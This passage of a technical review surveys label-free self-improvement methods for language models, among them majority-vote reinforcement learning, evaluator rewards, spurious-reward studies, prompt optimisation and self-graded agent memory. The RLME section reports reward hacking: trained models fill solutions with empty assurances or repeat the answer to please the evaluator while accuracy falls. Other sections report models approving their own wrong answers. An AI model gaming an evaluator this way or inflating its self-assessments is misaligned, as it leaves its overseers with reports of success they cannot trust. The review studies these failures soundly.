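2. If even the most common answer has too few votes, the program sets all the rewards for that problem to zero and subtracts a fixed penalty from every attempt's advantage. All the attempts become less probable, which pushes the model to try something else.
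3. Before training, the original model votes on every problem, and problems with little agreement get smaller updates for the whole run. The model can't raise these weights later by becoming more confident.

The pencil problem shows what the first change does. A plain majority vote gives the two attempts that ended in 45 an advantage of +1 and the other two −1. Suppose instead that each answer is weighted by its share of the vote, 0.5 for 45 and 0.25 each for 55 and 113. The program calculates the advantages once for each pseudo-label and takes the weighted average, which is about +0.21 for the attempts that ended in 45 and −0.21 for the others. (RESTRAIN's actual weights follow a bell-shaped curve, so the exact values would differ.) Training still favours the wrong answer, but only about a fifth as strongly.

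On Qwen3-4B-Base, RESTRAIN averaged 51.0% over the six benchmarks, within 0.4 points of training with real labels. It trailed training with labels by 2.0 to 3.6 points on each of the four mathematics benchmarks, but made up the difference mainly on MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science and mathematics questions, where it scored 80.9% against 73.7%. The training problems were all mathematics, and on the four mathematics benchmarks the average rose from 34.3% to 46.1% with RESTRAIN and to 49.0% with labels. RESTRAIN's gain was therefore about four fifths of the gain from labels, and twice TTRL's.

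RESTRAIN raised the score of a second model, the Llama-derived OctoThinker Hybrid-8B, from 19.2% to 35.8%, compared with 39.6% for training with labels. Some of this improvement must have come from better-formatted answers. Before this training, the model scored 8.6% on MMLU-STEM, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it was probably failing to give its answers in a form the grading program could read.

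### RLME: questions put to an evaluator

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) replace the majority vote with an evaluator model's judgment. In their method, RLME, they give the evaluator the problem, the finished solution and the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward is the logarithm of the probability the evaluator assigns to "Yes". The evaluator can be another model or the model being trained.

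Suppose the evaluator gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 after a correct solution and 0.9 after a confidently written wrong one. The rewards are the natural logs of these probabilities, −0.51 and −0.11. RLME subtracts their mean, −0.31, without dividing by the standard deviation, so the correct solution gets an advantage of −0.20 and the wrong one +0.20. For RLME to work, the evaluator has to favor correct solutions more often than it favors confidently written wrong ones.

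At first, with Qwen3-4B-Base as its own evaluator, accuracy on GSM8K rose from about 30% to over 90%, following nearly the same curve as with real labels. In much longer runs, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell sharply. The solutions filled up with empty assurances that no other answer was logically possible, or repeated the final answer repeatedly. Averaging the judgements of four different models made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse, because the model being trained found patterns that most of them rated highly.

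A few real labels did prevent it. When Rentschler and Roberts added the correct answer to 10% of the evaluator's prompts, accuracy stayed stable in the long runs, and with 1% it declined only slightly. This version is no longer label-free, but it suggests a cheap compromise for a developer who can have one problem in a hundred marked by hand. They tested it on grade-school arithmetic, where it is easy to compare a solution with the correct answer. It is not yet known whether so few labels would be enough on harder problems.

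### U-OPSD: a teacher with a voted solution

On-policy self-distillation normally gives the teacher a worked solution from a dataset. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation without Any Supervision*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) present U-OPSD, which gives the teacher one of the model's own attempts instead.

1. The model writes eight attempts at a problem.
2. If at least half of them agree, the longest attempt among these becomes the reference solution. Otherwise the program skips the problem.
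3. The teacher reads this solution, and the student learns from the teacher's token probabilities on attempts that ended in a different answer. If there are none, the program skips the problem too.

The method therefore corrects attempts that disagree with the majority answer, even when the majority is wrong. If five of eight attempts at the pencil problem ended in 45, the teacher would read a mistaken solution, and the student would practise on the attempts that ended in 55. In a check on 64 training problems, 94.0% passed the threshold and 86.7% of the resulting pseudo-labels were right, so about eight of sixty were wrong.

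| Training of Qwen3 | 4B, thinking off | 8B, thinking off | 4B, thinking on | 8B, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 43.6 | 74.9 | 76.1 |
| GRPO, real labels | 45.9 | 45.4 | 76.4 | 76.9 |
| OPSD, real solutions | 46.3 | 52.0 | 76.2 | 78.0 |
| TTRL | 41.8 | 43.5 | 75.8 | 77.0 |
| U-OPSD | 49.5 | 54.3 | 77.1 | 78.0 |

Scores are average percentages over five mathematics benchmarks. With thinking mode off, U-OPSD beat OPSD by 3.2 points at 4B and 2.3 at 8B without using any solutions from the dataset. TTRL did poorly here, but it had a limited budget and was trained on separate problems, whereas in its own paper it was trained on the test questions.

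The lead over OPSD is less certain than the gain over the untrained model. Li and colleagues ran each configuration once and chose the checkpoints by test score. A related run of the 8B model, with the same threshold and number of attempts, scored 57.1%, so chance or small differences in set-up can change the result by more than 2.3 points. U-OPSD also trained on attempts of up to 4,096 tokens, compared with 1,024 for OPSD.

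It is also unclear how much the vote contributes. Ichihara and colleagues found that Qwen3 improved more when its teacher read the solution to a different problem than when it read the right one (see the section on reference-free controls). U-OPSD has no such control, though its own tests give some reason to want one. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 30% should have let in more wrong pseudo-labels, yet the score rose from 57.1% to 58.6%. At a threshold of 90%, the score fell to 44.4%, barely above the untrained model. When the teacher read only the voted answer, without the working, the student ended below its starting score. These results suggest that the student needs a long worked example and plenty of practice, but they don't show how correct the example has to be.

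### Rewards by coin toss

A model that improves when rewarded for matching its own majority vote may have learned from information in the votes, or it may have improved for some other reason. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) separated these possibilities by making the reward worse in stages. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems from the same collection each time and tested it on MATH-500, where it scored 49.4% before training. For the run that rewarded wrong answers, they used only the problems on which the model's majority vote was wrong.

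| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| A common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The majority vote did almost as well as real labels, but rewards assigned by coin toss, which contain no information about the answer, gave nearly four fifths of the vote's gain. A close match with real labels is therefore weak evidence of the votes' quality for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. Zuo and colleagues made such a comparison with this model and benchmark, and Shafayat and colleagues used the same model throughout.

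With random or wrong rewards, the scores of Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or fell. Shao and colleagues also repeated TTRL on ten models and found that it consistently improved Qwen models but, with few exceptions, not the others. The original TTRL paper reported more favourable results, with gains for several Llama and Mistral models, though these were usually smaller than Qwen's.

Random rewards may help Qwen2.5-Math-7B partly because training makes it write its reasoning as a Python program more often. The model can't run the code, but its answers were right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't. Training raised the share of answers with code from 65% to around 90% or more, even with useless rewards.

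The published version of *Spurious Rewards* traces the effect to the clip in GRPO, which differs from the one in OPSD. GRPO's clip limits how far a token's probability can move in one round of updates, typically to within 20% of its old value. Above the upper limit, GRPO ignores further positive rewards but still applies negative ones, so random rewards push the token back down on average. Below the lower limit, they push it back up. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the clip can only push it up. A token at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, and the bias disappears. Random rewards thus strengthen whatever the model already does with high probability.

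*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this account, arguing that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) lists three competing explanations (clipping, memorised benchmark problems and the model's general strength) and treats the question as open.

The effect is not limited to Qwen. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), an OLMo-2 checkpoint's score on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% after training with coin-toss rewards. Each training prompt was an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, followed by random tokens in place of the problem. Training on the random tokens alone had a sharply different outcome. Because the prompts contained no actual problems and the rewards were random, the model must have had most of the ability already.

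### Scores that start too low

Some of these gains are large because the baseline scores were below what the models could already do. Wu and colleagues found that the standard chat format sharply lowered the scores of Qwen2.5 models before reinforcement learning. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain on MATH-500 only brought it back to the score it could reach without that format.

TTRL's own results contain a sign of the same problem. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 36.3% of the medium ones. A model that does worse on easier problems is probably failing for some reason other than difficulty. After training, it solved 71.2% of the easiest problems, and its average answer to them shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624, with a limit of 3,072. Part of the gain may have come from learning to finish within the limit and state the answer clearly.

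Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a method which claims to improve reasoning should at least beat better prompting, which requires no training. Teaching a model to finish its answers is useful, and a majority vote may be a good way to do it, but this is a much smaller achievement than teaching the model to solve problems it could not solve before.

### Benchmarks in the training data

Another explanation for the gains is that the model's training data included the test problems. Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and had them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and, given only the partial text, answered 53.6% of the problems correctly. The rates for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set of newer problems, Qwen reproduced none and answered 2.0% correctly. It completed 42.2% of the AMC problems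 and 20.0% of the 2024 AIME problems word for word, but none from the 2025 AIME.

This is a form of gold-label leakage in which the answer enters before the self-improvement loop begins. The model learns problems and solutions from the internet during pretraining, and later training only has to elicit them. A loop that never uses reference answers can therefore still produce a score that depends on them, and inspecting the loop would not reveal this.

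To test whether memorization explains the effect of random rewards, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic expressions that could not have been in any training set. On these, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily with correct rewards. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse. They conclude that spurious rewards succeed because of contamination, not mathematical ability.

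The experiment supports this conclusion but doesn't settle it. The correct reward measured how close the answer came, so it carried more information than the pass-or-fail rewards on MATH-500. Long sums with fractions may also give the model less opportunity to use the habits that random rewards strengthen. And memorised benchmark problems don't easily explain the OLMo-2 experiment with random tokens, particularly as *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found no sign of memorisation in the OLMo-2 model it tested.

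Contamination is also a practical concern for the later methods RESTRAIN, RLME and U-OPSD, which all rely mainly on Qwen3. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* found the same pattern in Qwen3-8B as in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and Wu and colleagues report similar results for the Qwen3 family. The most useful evidence for these methods would come from problems written after the model's release, from several model families, and from a control run with random rewards, which *Spurious Rewards* recommends as a routine check. This control serves the same purpose as a reference-free control in self-distillation. On the 2025 AIME, which was written after the tested models' training data had been collected, Shao and colleagues found a clear advantage for real labels, while the other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

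### Is it fair to train on the test questions?

TTRL's main scores are for the same questions it trained on. This is a fair measurement in one situation, when someone has a fixed batch of hard problems and no answers. They could train on the batch in the same way and would get whatever improvement the vote provides. Adapting a model to the data at hand has a long history in machine learning, and TTRL trains without the answers, so there is no label to leak.

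The benchmark score doesn't measure how well the trained model answers questions it hasn't practised, which is what matters to a person who asks one new question. Comparing the score with that of a model that answered each question once is also misleading. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, Zuo and colleagues ran 80 rounds with 64 answers per problem, so the model generated 5,120 answers to each problem before the test began. The natural comparison is with a majority vote by the untrained model. Shafayat and colleagues compared majority votes of 32 answers before and after training on the test questions, and found a noticeable but fairly limited improvement.

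Questions the model didn't train on are a better guide to what it has learned. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark at a time and tested it on the others, where its accuracy also rose substantially. The model therefore hadn't merely settled on answers to particular test questions. But random rewards also raise this model's scores on these benchmarks, so the same test still needs to be run with random rewards to show what the votes added.

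## Lessons stored between tasks: labelled prompt tuning and self-graded memory

Training on majority votes changes the model's weights, but an agent can also improve with its weights fixed by writing down what it learned on one task and reading it before the next. Reflexion's agents kept notes only for further attempts at the same problem. Newer methods carry text over to new problems, as a rewritten prompt or a growing memory. Some of these methods use reference answers to decide what to keep. Others rely on the agent's own judgement, so the agent can save a mistake as a success and later repeat it.

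### Rewriting the prompt from marked examples

In reflective prompt optimisation, a model reads graded examples of its own work and rewrites its instructions. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) builds a search around this step.

1. The model works through a few training examples under the current prompt.
2. A feedback function scores each output and explains the score, for example with a compiler's error message or a list of unmet requirements.
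3. A model reads the prompt, the outputs and the feedback, and writes a new prompt.
4. If the new prompt does better on the same examples, the program tests it on a separate validation set and adds it to a pool.

The program then picks another prompt to revise from those that scored highest on at least one validation example, which keeps the search from refining only one prompt. When the budget runs out, it returns the prompt with the highest average score on the validation set.

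Reference answers can shape the final prompt because the feedback can quote them and because they determine the validation scores used to select it. As with RLVR, the search doesn't use the test questions, but the improvement depends on labels.

With Qwen3-8B, GEPA raised the average score on six benchmarks from 45.2% to 54.9%. GRPO reached 48.9% with 24,000 attempts per benchmark, more than three times as many as GEPA used on any of them. GRPO did better on the 2025 AIME, scoring 38.0% to GEPA's 32.0%. The prompts that GEPA tuned with Qwen3-8B also raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9.0 points, so they must do more than work around Qwen3-8B's weaknesses.

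Another result shows that a prompt chosen by its validation score can do worse than the original on the test set. A variant of GEPA that also merges prompts lowered Qwen3-8B's test score on IFBench, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, from 36.9% to 28.2%. The original prompt was in the pool throughout, so the winning prompt must have scored at least as well on the validation set.

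### Calibration gains that did not carry over

In *What Should the Reflector See?*, Zhou and Cheng (2026) measured this problem on five datasets. They kept a search similar to GEPA's and varied what the model reads before it rewrites the prompt. Qwen3.5-9B both answered the questions and wrote the prompts. Each dataset had separate training, calibration and test sets, usually of 100, 150 and 150 examples, and they used the calibration set to choose the winning prompt.

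They compared nine strategies. Some differed in which examples they showed the model: only its failures, a random mix of attempts, an even mix of failures and successes, or none. Another had a model judge choose among the new prompts. One more told the prompt writer to record subject knowledge, and another told it to leave that knowledge out.

Showing only failures gave the largest average test gain, 8.0 points. Most of it came from LiveBench-Math, a set of competition and symbolic mathematics problems, where accuracy rose from 34.0% to 67.7%. The average gain on the other four datasets was 1.5 points.

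| Dataset | Starting accuracy, % | Average calibration gain | Average test gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench-Math | 34.0 | +12.7 | +15.4 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 62.7 | +1.8 | +4.4 |
| GPQA (science) | 65.3 | +4.9 | −1.7 |
| HotpotQA | 37.6 | +2.6 | +1.4 |
| IFBench | 30.0 | +10.7 | +2.9 |

Gains are in percentage points, averaged over the nine strategies. On GPQA, eight strategies replaced the starting prompt and the ninth kept it. All eight replacements raised the calibration score, by 4.0 to 7.3 points, but lowered the test score, by 0.4 to 3.6 points.

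Luck could account for most of the calibration gain on GPQA. A new prompt changed whether the answer was right on roughly a fifth of the test questions. If the same fraction changes on 150 calibration questions, the difference in score between two equally good prompts has a standard deviation of nearly four points. The highest-scoring of ten new prompts would then beat the original by about four points on average, even if all of them were only as good as the original.

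Zhou and Cheng warn that the gap between calibration and test gains does not directly measure overfitting, because one set of questions may be harder than the other. On both mathematics datasets, the test gains were larger than the calibration gains. Zhou and Cheng ran each search only once per strategy and dataset, so small differences between strategies mean little.

The labels helped even when the model writing the prompts never saw them. In one strategy, the model wrote prompts without examples, and labelled examples were used only to choose which prompts to keep. This gained 4.5 points on average, compared with 3.6 when the model also read a random mix of marked attempts.

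### What the labels left in the prompts

Zhou and Cheng publish the winning prompts, and some contain material from the training examples. For HotpotQA, the strategy of asking for subject knowledge produced a prompt that named Mick Jackson as the director of a film about Morrie Schwartz and gave the correct spelling of his name. Another prompt includes the fact that Purdue University is in West Lafayette, Indiana, although its writer was not told to record facts. GEPA's published prompt for the same dataset includes "Madeira archipelago population in 2011" as a suggested search query, which looks like it came from a training question.

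Facts like these can inflate a score if researchers test the prompt on the questions that produced it, because the prompt then contains some of the answers. With separate test questions, they are mostly useless. The prompt with the film director raised HotpotQA accuracy by 6.0 points, but the best prompt, which raised it by 7.8, contained no names of people from the examples. Both prompts included an instruction to use the model's own knowledge when the supplied paragraphs lacked a fact, and that instruction probably produced the gains.

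The large gain on LiveBench-Math came from answer formatting rather than better reasoning. Some of its multiple-choice questions include an instruction to write the chosen letter five times. The grading program evidently accepted only a single letter, because one of the two best prompts quotes feedback that the answer was "EEEEE" but should have been "E". The failures-only prompt, which instructs the model to ignore requests to repeat the letter, scored 67.7%. The even-mix prompt, which instructs it to put a single letter in the answer box, scored 62.2%. The other seven prompts, some of which instructed the model to repeat the letter as asked, scored between 40.8% and 47.3%.

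Zhou and Cheng suggest that instructions written from failures may improve reusable reasoning procedures, though they say their figures don't establish this. Much of the gain seems more likely to come from learning the grader's convention. The test score still accurately measures performance under that grader, but a user who really wanted five letters would get one. Separate test questions can't reveal this problem because the same program marks them.

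### Memories that the agent marks itself

Without labels, the agent has to judge which of its past attempts succeeded. To measure how well models do this, Asadolahi and colleagues had them answer factual questions and grade their own answers, then compared the grades with the reference answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of its wrong answers, GPT-5.4 approved 41%, and GPT-5.4-mini approved 54%. The marking differed between these tests, so the figures can't be used to rank the models.

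A wrong answer with a high grade does more damage stored in memory than in a single reply, because the agent may consult it many times. Asadolahi and colleagues call the combination of inflated grades and repeated use the Echo Gap. Their first theorem gives the increase in the use of wrong memories caused by inflated grades when the agent prefers high-scoring memories.

Suppose a memory bank has W wrong entries and R right ones. Every right entry has a score of 1. Every wrong entry should have a score of 0 but has an inflated score b. The agent picks an entry with a probability proportional to e^(score/T), where a lower temperature T makes it favour high scores more strongly. The probability of picking a wrong entry is

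W·e^(b/T) / ( W·e^(b/T) + R·e^(1/T) )

Dividing this by its value at b = 0 gives the amplification:

A = e^(b/T) · ( W + R·e^(1/T) ) / ( W·e^(b/T) + R·e^(1/T) )

Suppose a memory has 20 wrong and 80 right entries, the inflated score b for wrong entries is 0.8, and the temperature T is 0.5. Each wrong entry then has a weight of e^(b/T), about 4.95, and each right entry has a weight of e^(1/T), about 7.39. The agent picks a wrong entry 99 / (99 + 591) = 14.4% of the time, about 4.4 times as often as the 20 / (20 + 591) = 3.3% it would with accurate scores.

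The comparison is with a bank that has perfect scores, which nobody has without labels. An agent picking at random would choose a wrong entry 20% of the time, so even these inflated scores are better than none. The ratio also exaggerates the danger at low temperatures. At T = 0.1 it rises to nearly 2,900 because perfect scores would almost eliminate wrong picks, even though the chance of a wrong pick with the inflated scores falls to 3.3%.

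Many agents don't choose memories by score at all. They retrieve the most similar past tasks and show the model each one with its grade. Inflation then leaves the choice of memories unchanged but makes the model trust the wrong ones more. If τ(b) is the weight the model gives to a memory with score b, the amplification is

A = τ(b) / τ(0)

For example, a model that gave a weight of 0.3 to solutions marked wrong and 0.9 to solutions marked right would rely on a wrongly approved solution three times as much as it should. Asadolahi and colleagues tested an agent of this kind on BIRD, a benchmark of 1,534 questions that a model answers by writing SQL queries. For each new question, the agent reads the four most similar earlier questions, the queries it wrote for them, and the grades it gave those queries.

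On BIRD, the agent approved 90% of its right answers and 76% of its wrong ones. It got 32% of questions wrong when none of the memories it retrieved had been wrongly approved, and 61% wrong when all of them had. The pattern held for easy, medium and hard questions, so the benchmark's difficulty ratings don't explain it. A confusing database could still cause both the bad memories and the new mistakes.

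Asadolahi and colleagues also argue that the errors compound as the agent adds new answers to its memory. Starting from the 32% error rate, their model predicts that 28% of approved memories would be wrong without feedback and 45% with it. The observed figure was 42%, which they take as evidence of a feedback loop.

But this figure needs no loop. An otherwise identical agent without a memory got 47.6% of the questions wrong. If the same grader had marked its answers, then about 43% of the approved ones would have been wrong:

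0.476 × 0.76 / (0.476 × 0.76 + 0.524 × 0.90) = 0.43

The 32% is probably a poor starting point because it comes from questions whose neighbours the agent had answered well, and those questions are likely to be easier. The grader's leniency on BIRD is well documented, but the compounding is not.

### Why a stronger judge did not help

A better model can check the memories, but it will miss any mistakes it shares with the agent. Suppose an agent answers 45 to the pencil problem because it calculates 7 × 12 as 74, then marks its answer correct. A second model that makes the same error will also mark it correct, even if it is more accurate on other problems, whereas checking the multiplication with a calculator would expose the error.

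To make this precise, let b be the inflation in a stored score and ν the error in the second judge's score. If the program moves the stored score a fraction α of the way towards the judge's, the remaining inflation is

(1 − α)·b + α·ν

Now split the judge's error into a part that follows the agent's inflation and an unrelated part η, so that ν = β·b + η. The remaining inflation becomes

( 1 − α(1 − β) )·b + α·η

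If β is 0, moving halfway removes half the original inflation, apart from the noise in η. If β is 1, the judge repeats the agent's bias in full, so the correction removes nothing and adds noise. Under what Asadolahi and colleagues call the Error-Independence Assumption, a useful check must track the truth, and its errors must be largely unrelated to the agent's.

They tried several checks on Claude Haiku 4.5's memories, using reference answers only to evaluate the results. Before correction, the stored scores had a correlation of 0.22 with the truth.

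| Check | Correlation of its errors with the agent's inflation | Correlation of its scores with the truth | Correlation of stored scores with the truth after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the agent's repeated answers | −0.03 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Average of three GPT-5.4 models | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Comparison with retrieved documents | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

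Adding judges didn't help because the errors of the two strongest judges were correlated at 0.69. When all three judges agreed, they were right only 21% of the time. The comparison with documents worked because it used information that neither the agent nor the judges had.

Asadolahi and colleagues describe independence as a necessary condition, which is true only in a weak sense. Their proof rules out judges that repeat the agent's bias in full or exaggerate it. A judge that repeats only part of the bias can still help, and GPT-5.4 did help a little. The test was unusually hard for judges. Only 15 of the 144 answers the agent had approved were right, so the questions were mostly about facts it didn't know. A stronger model can't work out an obscure fact through more reasoning, but it might do much better at checking a calculation or a plan, where the text contains the evidence.

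### LUCID: demoting memories that show signs of error

On BIRD, Asadolahi and colleagues corrected the memory with answer-free signals instead of another model's opinion. Their method, LUCID, flags a stored query for any of three reasons:

- The query crashes, takes too long or gives different results when run twice.
- The result is empty, or contains only missing values, although the question expects an answer.
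- The query filters on a name that isn't in the question. If someone asks about schools in Fresno and the query looks for Alameda, the agent may have copied the name from another memory.

LUCID then changes the stored grade from right to wrong. The memory stays in the bank, where the agent can read it as an example of a failed attempt.

These checks miss most wrong queries, because a wrong query usually runs and returns something plausible. LUCID can still help if the memories it does flag are usually wrong. Let g be the average gain from demoting a wrong memory, h the average loss from demoting a good one, and ρ the share of flagged memories that are wrong. Demotion helps on average if

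ρ > h / (g + h)

In the experiments, 90% of flagged memories were wrong, compared with about 46% of all memories. Demoting flagged memories would therefore help overall even if losing a good memory did eight times as much harm as demoting a wrong one did good.

| Agent on BIRD | First question order, % | Second question order, % | Mean, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 52.4 | 52.4 | 52.4 |
| Self-graded memory | 53.8 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
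| LUCID | 55.7 | 58.1 | 56.9 |

LUCID beat self-graded memory by 1.9 points in the first order (95% interval 0.2 to 3.6) and by 3.9 in the second (2.1 to 5.6). The two agents differed only in the stored grades, so this is better evidence than the correlations that inflated grades do harm. But with only two runs on one benchmark, the size of the benefit is uncertain. The BIRD comparison also had no agent that demoted the same number of memories at random. On the factual questions, random demotion made the stored scores worse, so it is unlikely to explain LUCID's advantage here.

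Self-graded memory still beat no memory by 1.6 points. On this evidence, inflation removed much of a memory's benefit but not all of it. LUCID meets the middle grade of label independence, but the researchers needed labels to find out that its flags were reliable. A developer without labels would have to assume that they are.

### ReasoningBank: general advice from self-judged attempts

Other groups report larger gains from memories that agents judge themselves. In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested agents that browse websites and fix software. After each task, a language model judges from the record whether the agent succeeded, without a reference answer. The agent then extracts a few short pieces of advice, drawing strategies to repeat from successes and mistakes to avoid from failures. Before a new task, the program retrieves the advice from the most similar earlier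 tasks.

| Model and benchmark | No memory, % | ReasoningBank, % |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, WebArena | 40.5 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, WebArena | 46.7 | 53.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, WebArena | 41.7 | 46.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SWE-bench Verified | 34.2 | 38.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, SWE-bench Verified | 54.0 | 57.4 |

WebArena is a set of tasks on simulated websites, such as a shop and a discussion forum. On the shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate rose from 39.0% to 49.7% when it learned from all its attempts, and to 46.5% when it learned only from those judged successful, so it also learned something from its failures.

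The judge's verdicts were correct for 72.7% of the shopping attempts. To test how much the errors mattered, Ouyang and colleagues replaced the verdicts with true outcomes and then reversed a random share of them. Performance was similar when 70% to 90% of the verdicts were correct, and best when all of them were. They conclude that the method is robust to judging errors.

That conclusion covers only random errors. These are as likely to spoil the verdict on an obvious failure as on a convincing one, so the false lessons aren't consistently biased. A real judge is more likely to approve attempts that look successful, and it may approve the same kind of mistake every time. The experiment therefore satisfies the independence condition by design and can't show what happens when a judge violates it. The main reported gains are better evidence because they came from the real judge, including its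 errors.

### ACE: a playbook with and without labels

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct comparison in *Agentic Context Engineering*, where they ran the same method with and without labels. Their method, ACE, keeps a playbook of short entries. One copy of the model attempts a task, a second reads the attempt and draws lessons, and a third turns the lessons into new entries. Each entry also has counters for how often the model marked it as helpful or harmful.

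ACE adds and edits entries individually because rewriting a whole memory can destroy it. In one run with an earlier method, Dynamic Cheatsheet, the model compressed 18,282 tokens of notes into 122 in a single step. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without notes.

| Benchmark | No playbook, % | ACE with labels, % | ACE without labels, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 42.4 | 59.4 | 57.2 |
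| Formula | 67.5 | 85.5 | 83.0 |
| FiNER | 70.7 | 78.3 | 71.1 |

The model was DeepSeek-V3.1, and it built each playbook on training examples before the test. In AppWorld, an agent writes code to operate simulated apps such as email, and it can see whether the code runs. Its score was only 2.2 points lower without the labels. In FiNER, the model has to choose one of 139 tags for terms in financial reports, and the task itself doesn't show whether it chose correctly. Its gain there fell from 7.6 points to 0.4 without labels. When it built the playbook during the test, answering each question before learning from it, it gained 6.0 points with labels and lost 3.4 without them.

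Zhang and colleagues explain that misleading signals can pollute the playbook when the model has no reliable feedback. Formula, which asks for financial calculations, fits this explanation less well, because ACE gained 15.5 points on it without labels. Perhaps a model can recheck a calculation more reliably than a choice among similar tags.

Without labels, the same method still raised FiNER accuracy by 4.7 points for GPT-5.1 and 3.1 points for GPT-OSS-120B. Dynamic Cheatsheet without labels lowered FiNER accuracy on all four models tested, by between 2.4 and 10.8 points. With labels, it raised DeepSeek-V3.1's accuracy by 3.5 points, so the missing labels explain at least part of the drop.

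ACE also passed a robustness test that has the same limitation as ReasoningBank's. The researchers had the model write a deliberately harmful lesson at regular intervals while it built the FiNER playbook. With a harmful lesson every five steps, accuracy was still 76.1%, and it fell below the starting score only when every lesson was harmful. But the other lessons came from the version with labels, and the schedule of harmful lessons was unrelated to the model's own weaknesses.

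### When to expect a gain

These results are consistent with self-graded memory helping more when the agent can tell its successes from its failures. On BIRD, the published rates imply that the agent approved about 84% of its answers and that its grades were right about 60% of the time. Approving everything would have been right 54% of the time, so the grades contained little information, and memory added 1.6 points. ReasoningBank's judge was right 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks, and memory added 10.7 points. The two systems differ in too many other ways for this to be a controlled comparison, but the direction fits Asadolahi and colleagues' claim that self-graded memory can help when looking right is a good guide to being right.

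Self-judged memory should help most in tasks like those of AppWorld, where actions have visible consequences such as an order confirmation or a program crash. It should help least when a wrong answer looks just like a right one, as with a financial tag or an SQL query that returns a believable table.

What the agent stores probably matters too. ReasoningBank stores general advice, such as checking every page of results, which can be sound even if the attempt behind it failed. The BIRD agent stores whole queries, so a planner that copies a wrong one repeats its error. This could explain some of the difference in gains, but neither group compared the two kinds of memory under the same judge.

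A developer could estimate the risk by grading a small sample of stored attempts by hand. The share of wrong attempts that the agent approved, and whether those attempts have a mistake in common, are more informative than the overall accuracy of the agent's grades. If they do have a mistake in common, a second language model is not worth paying for until someone has checked that it catches that mistake. Running the stored code again or looking up a source may catch it at lower cost.
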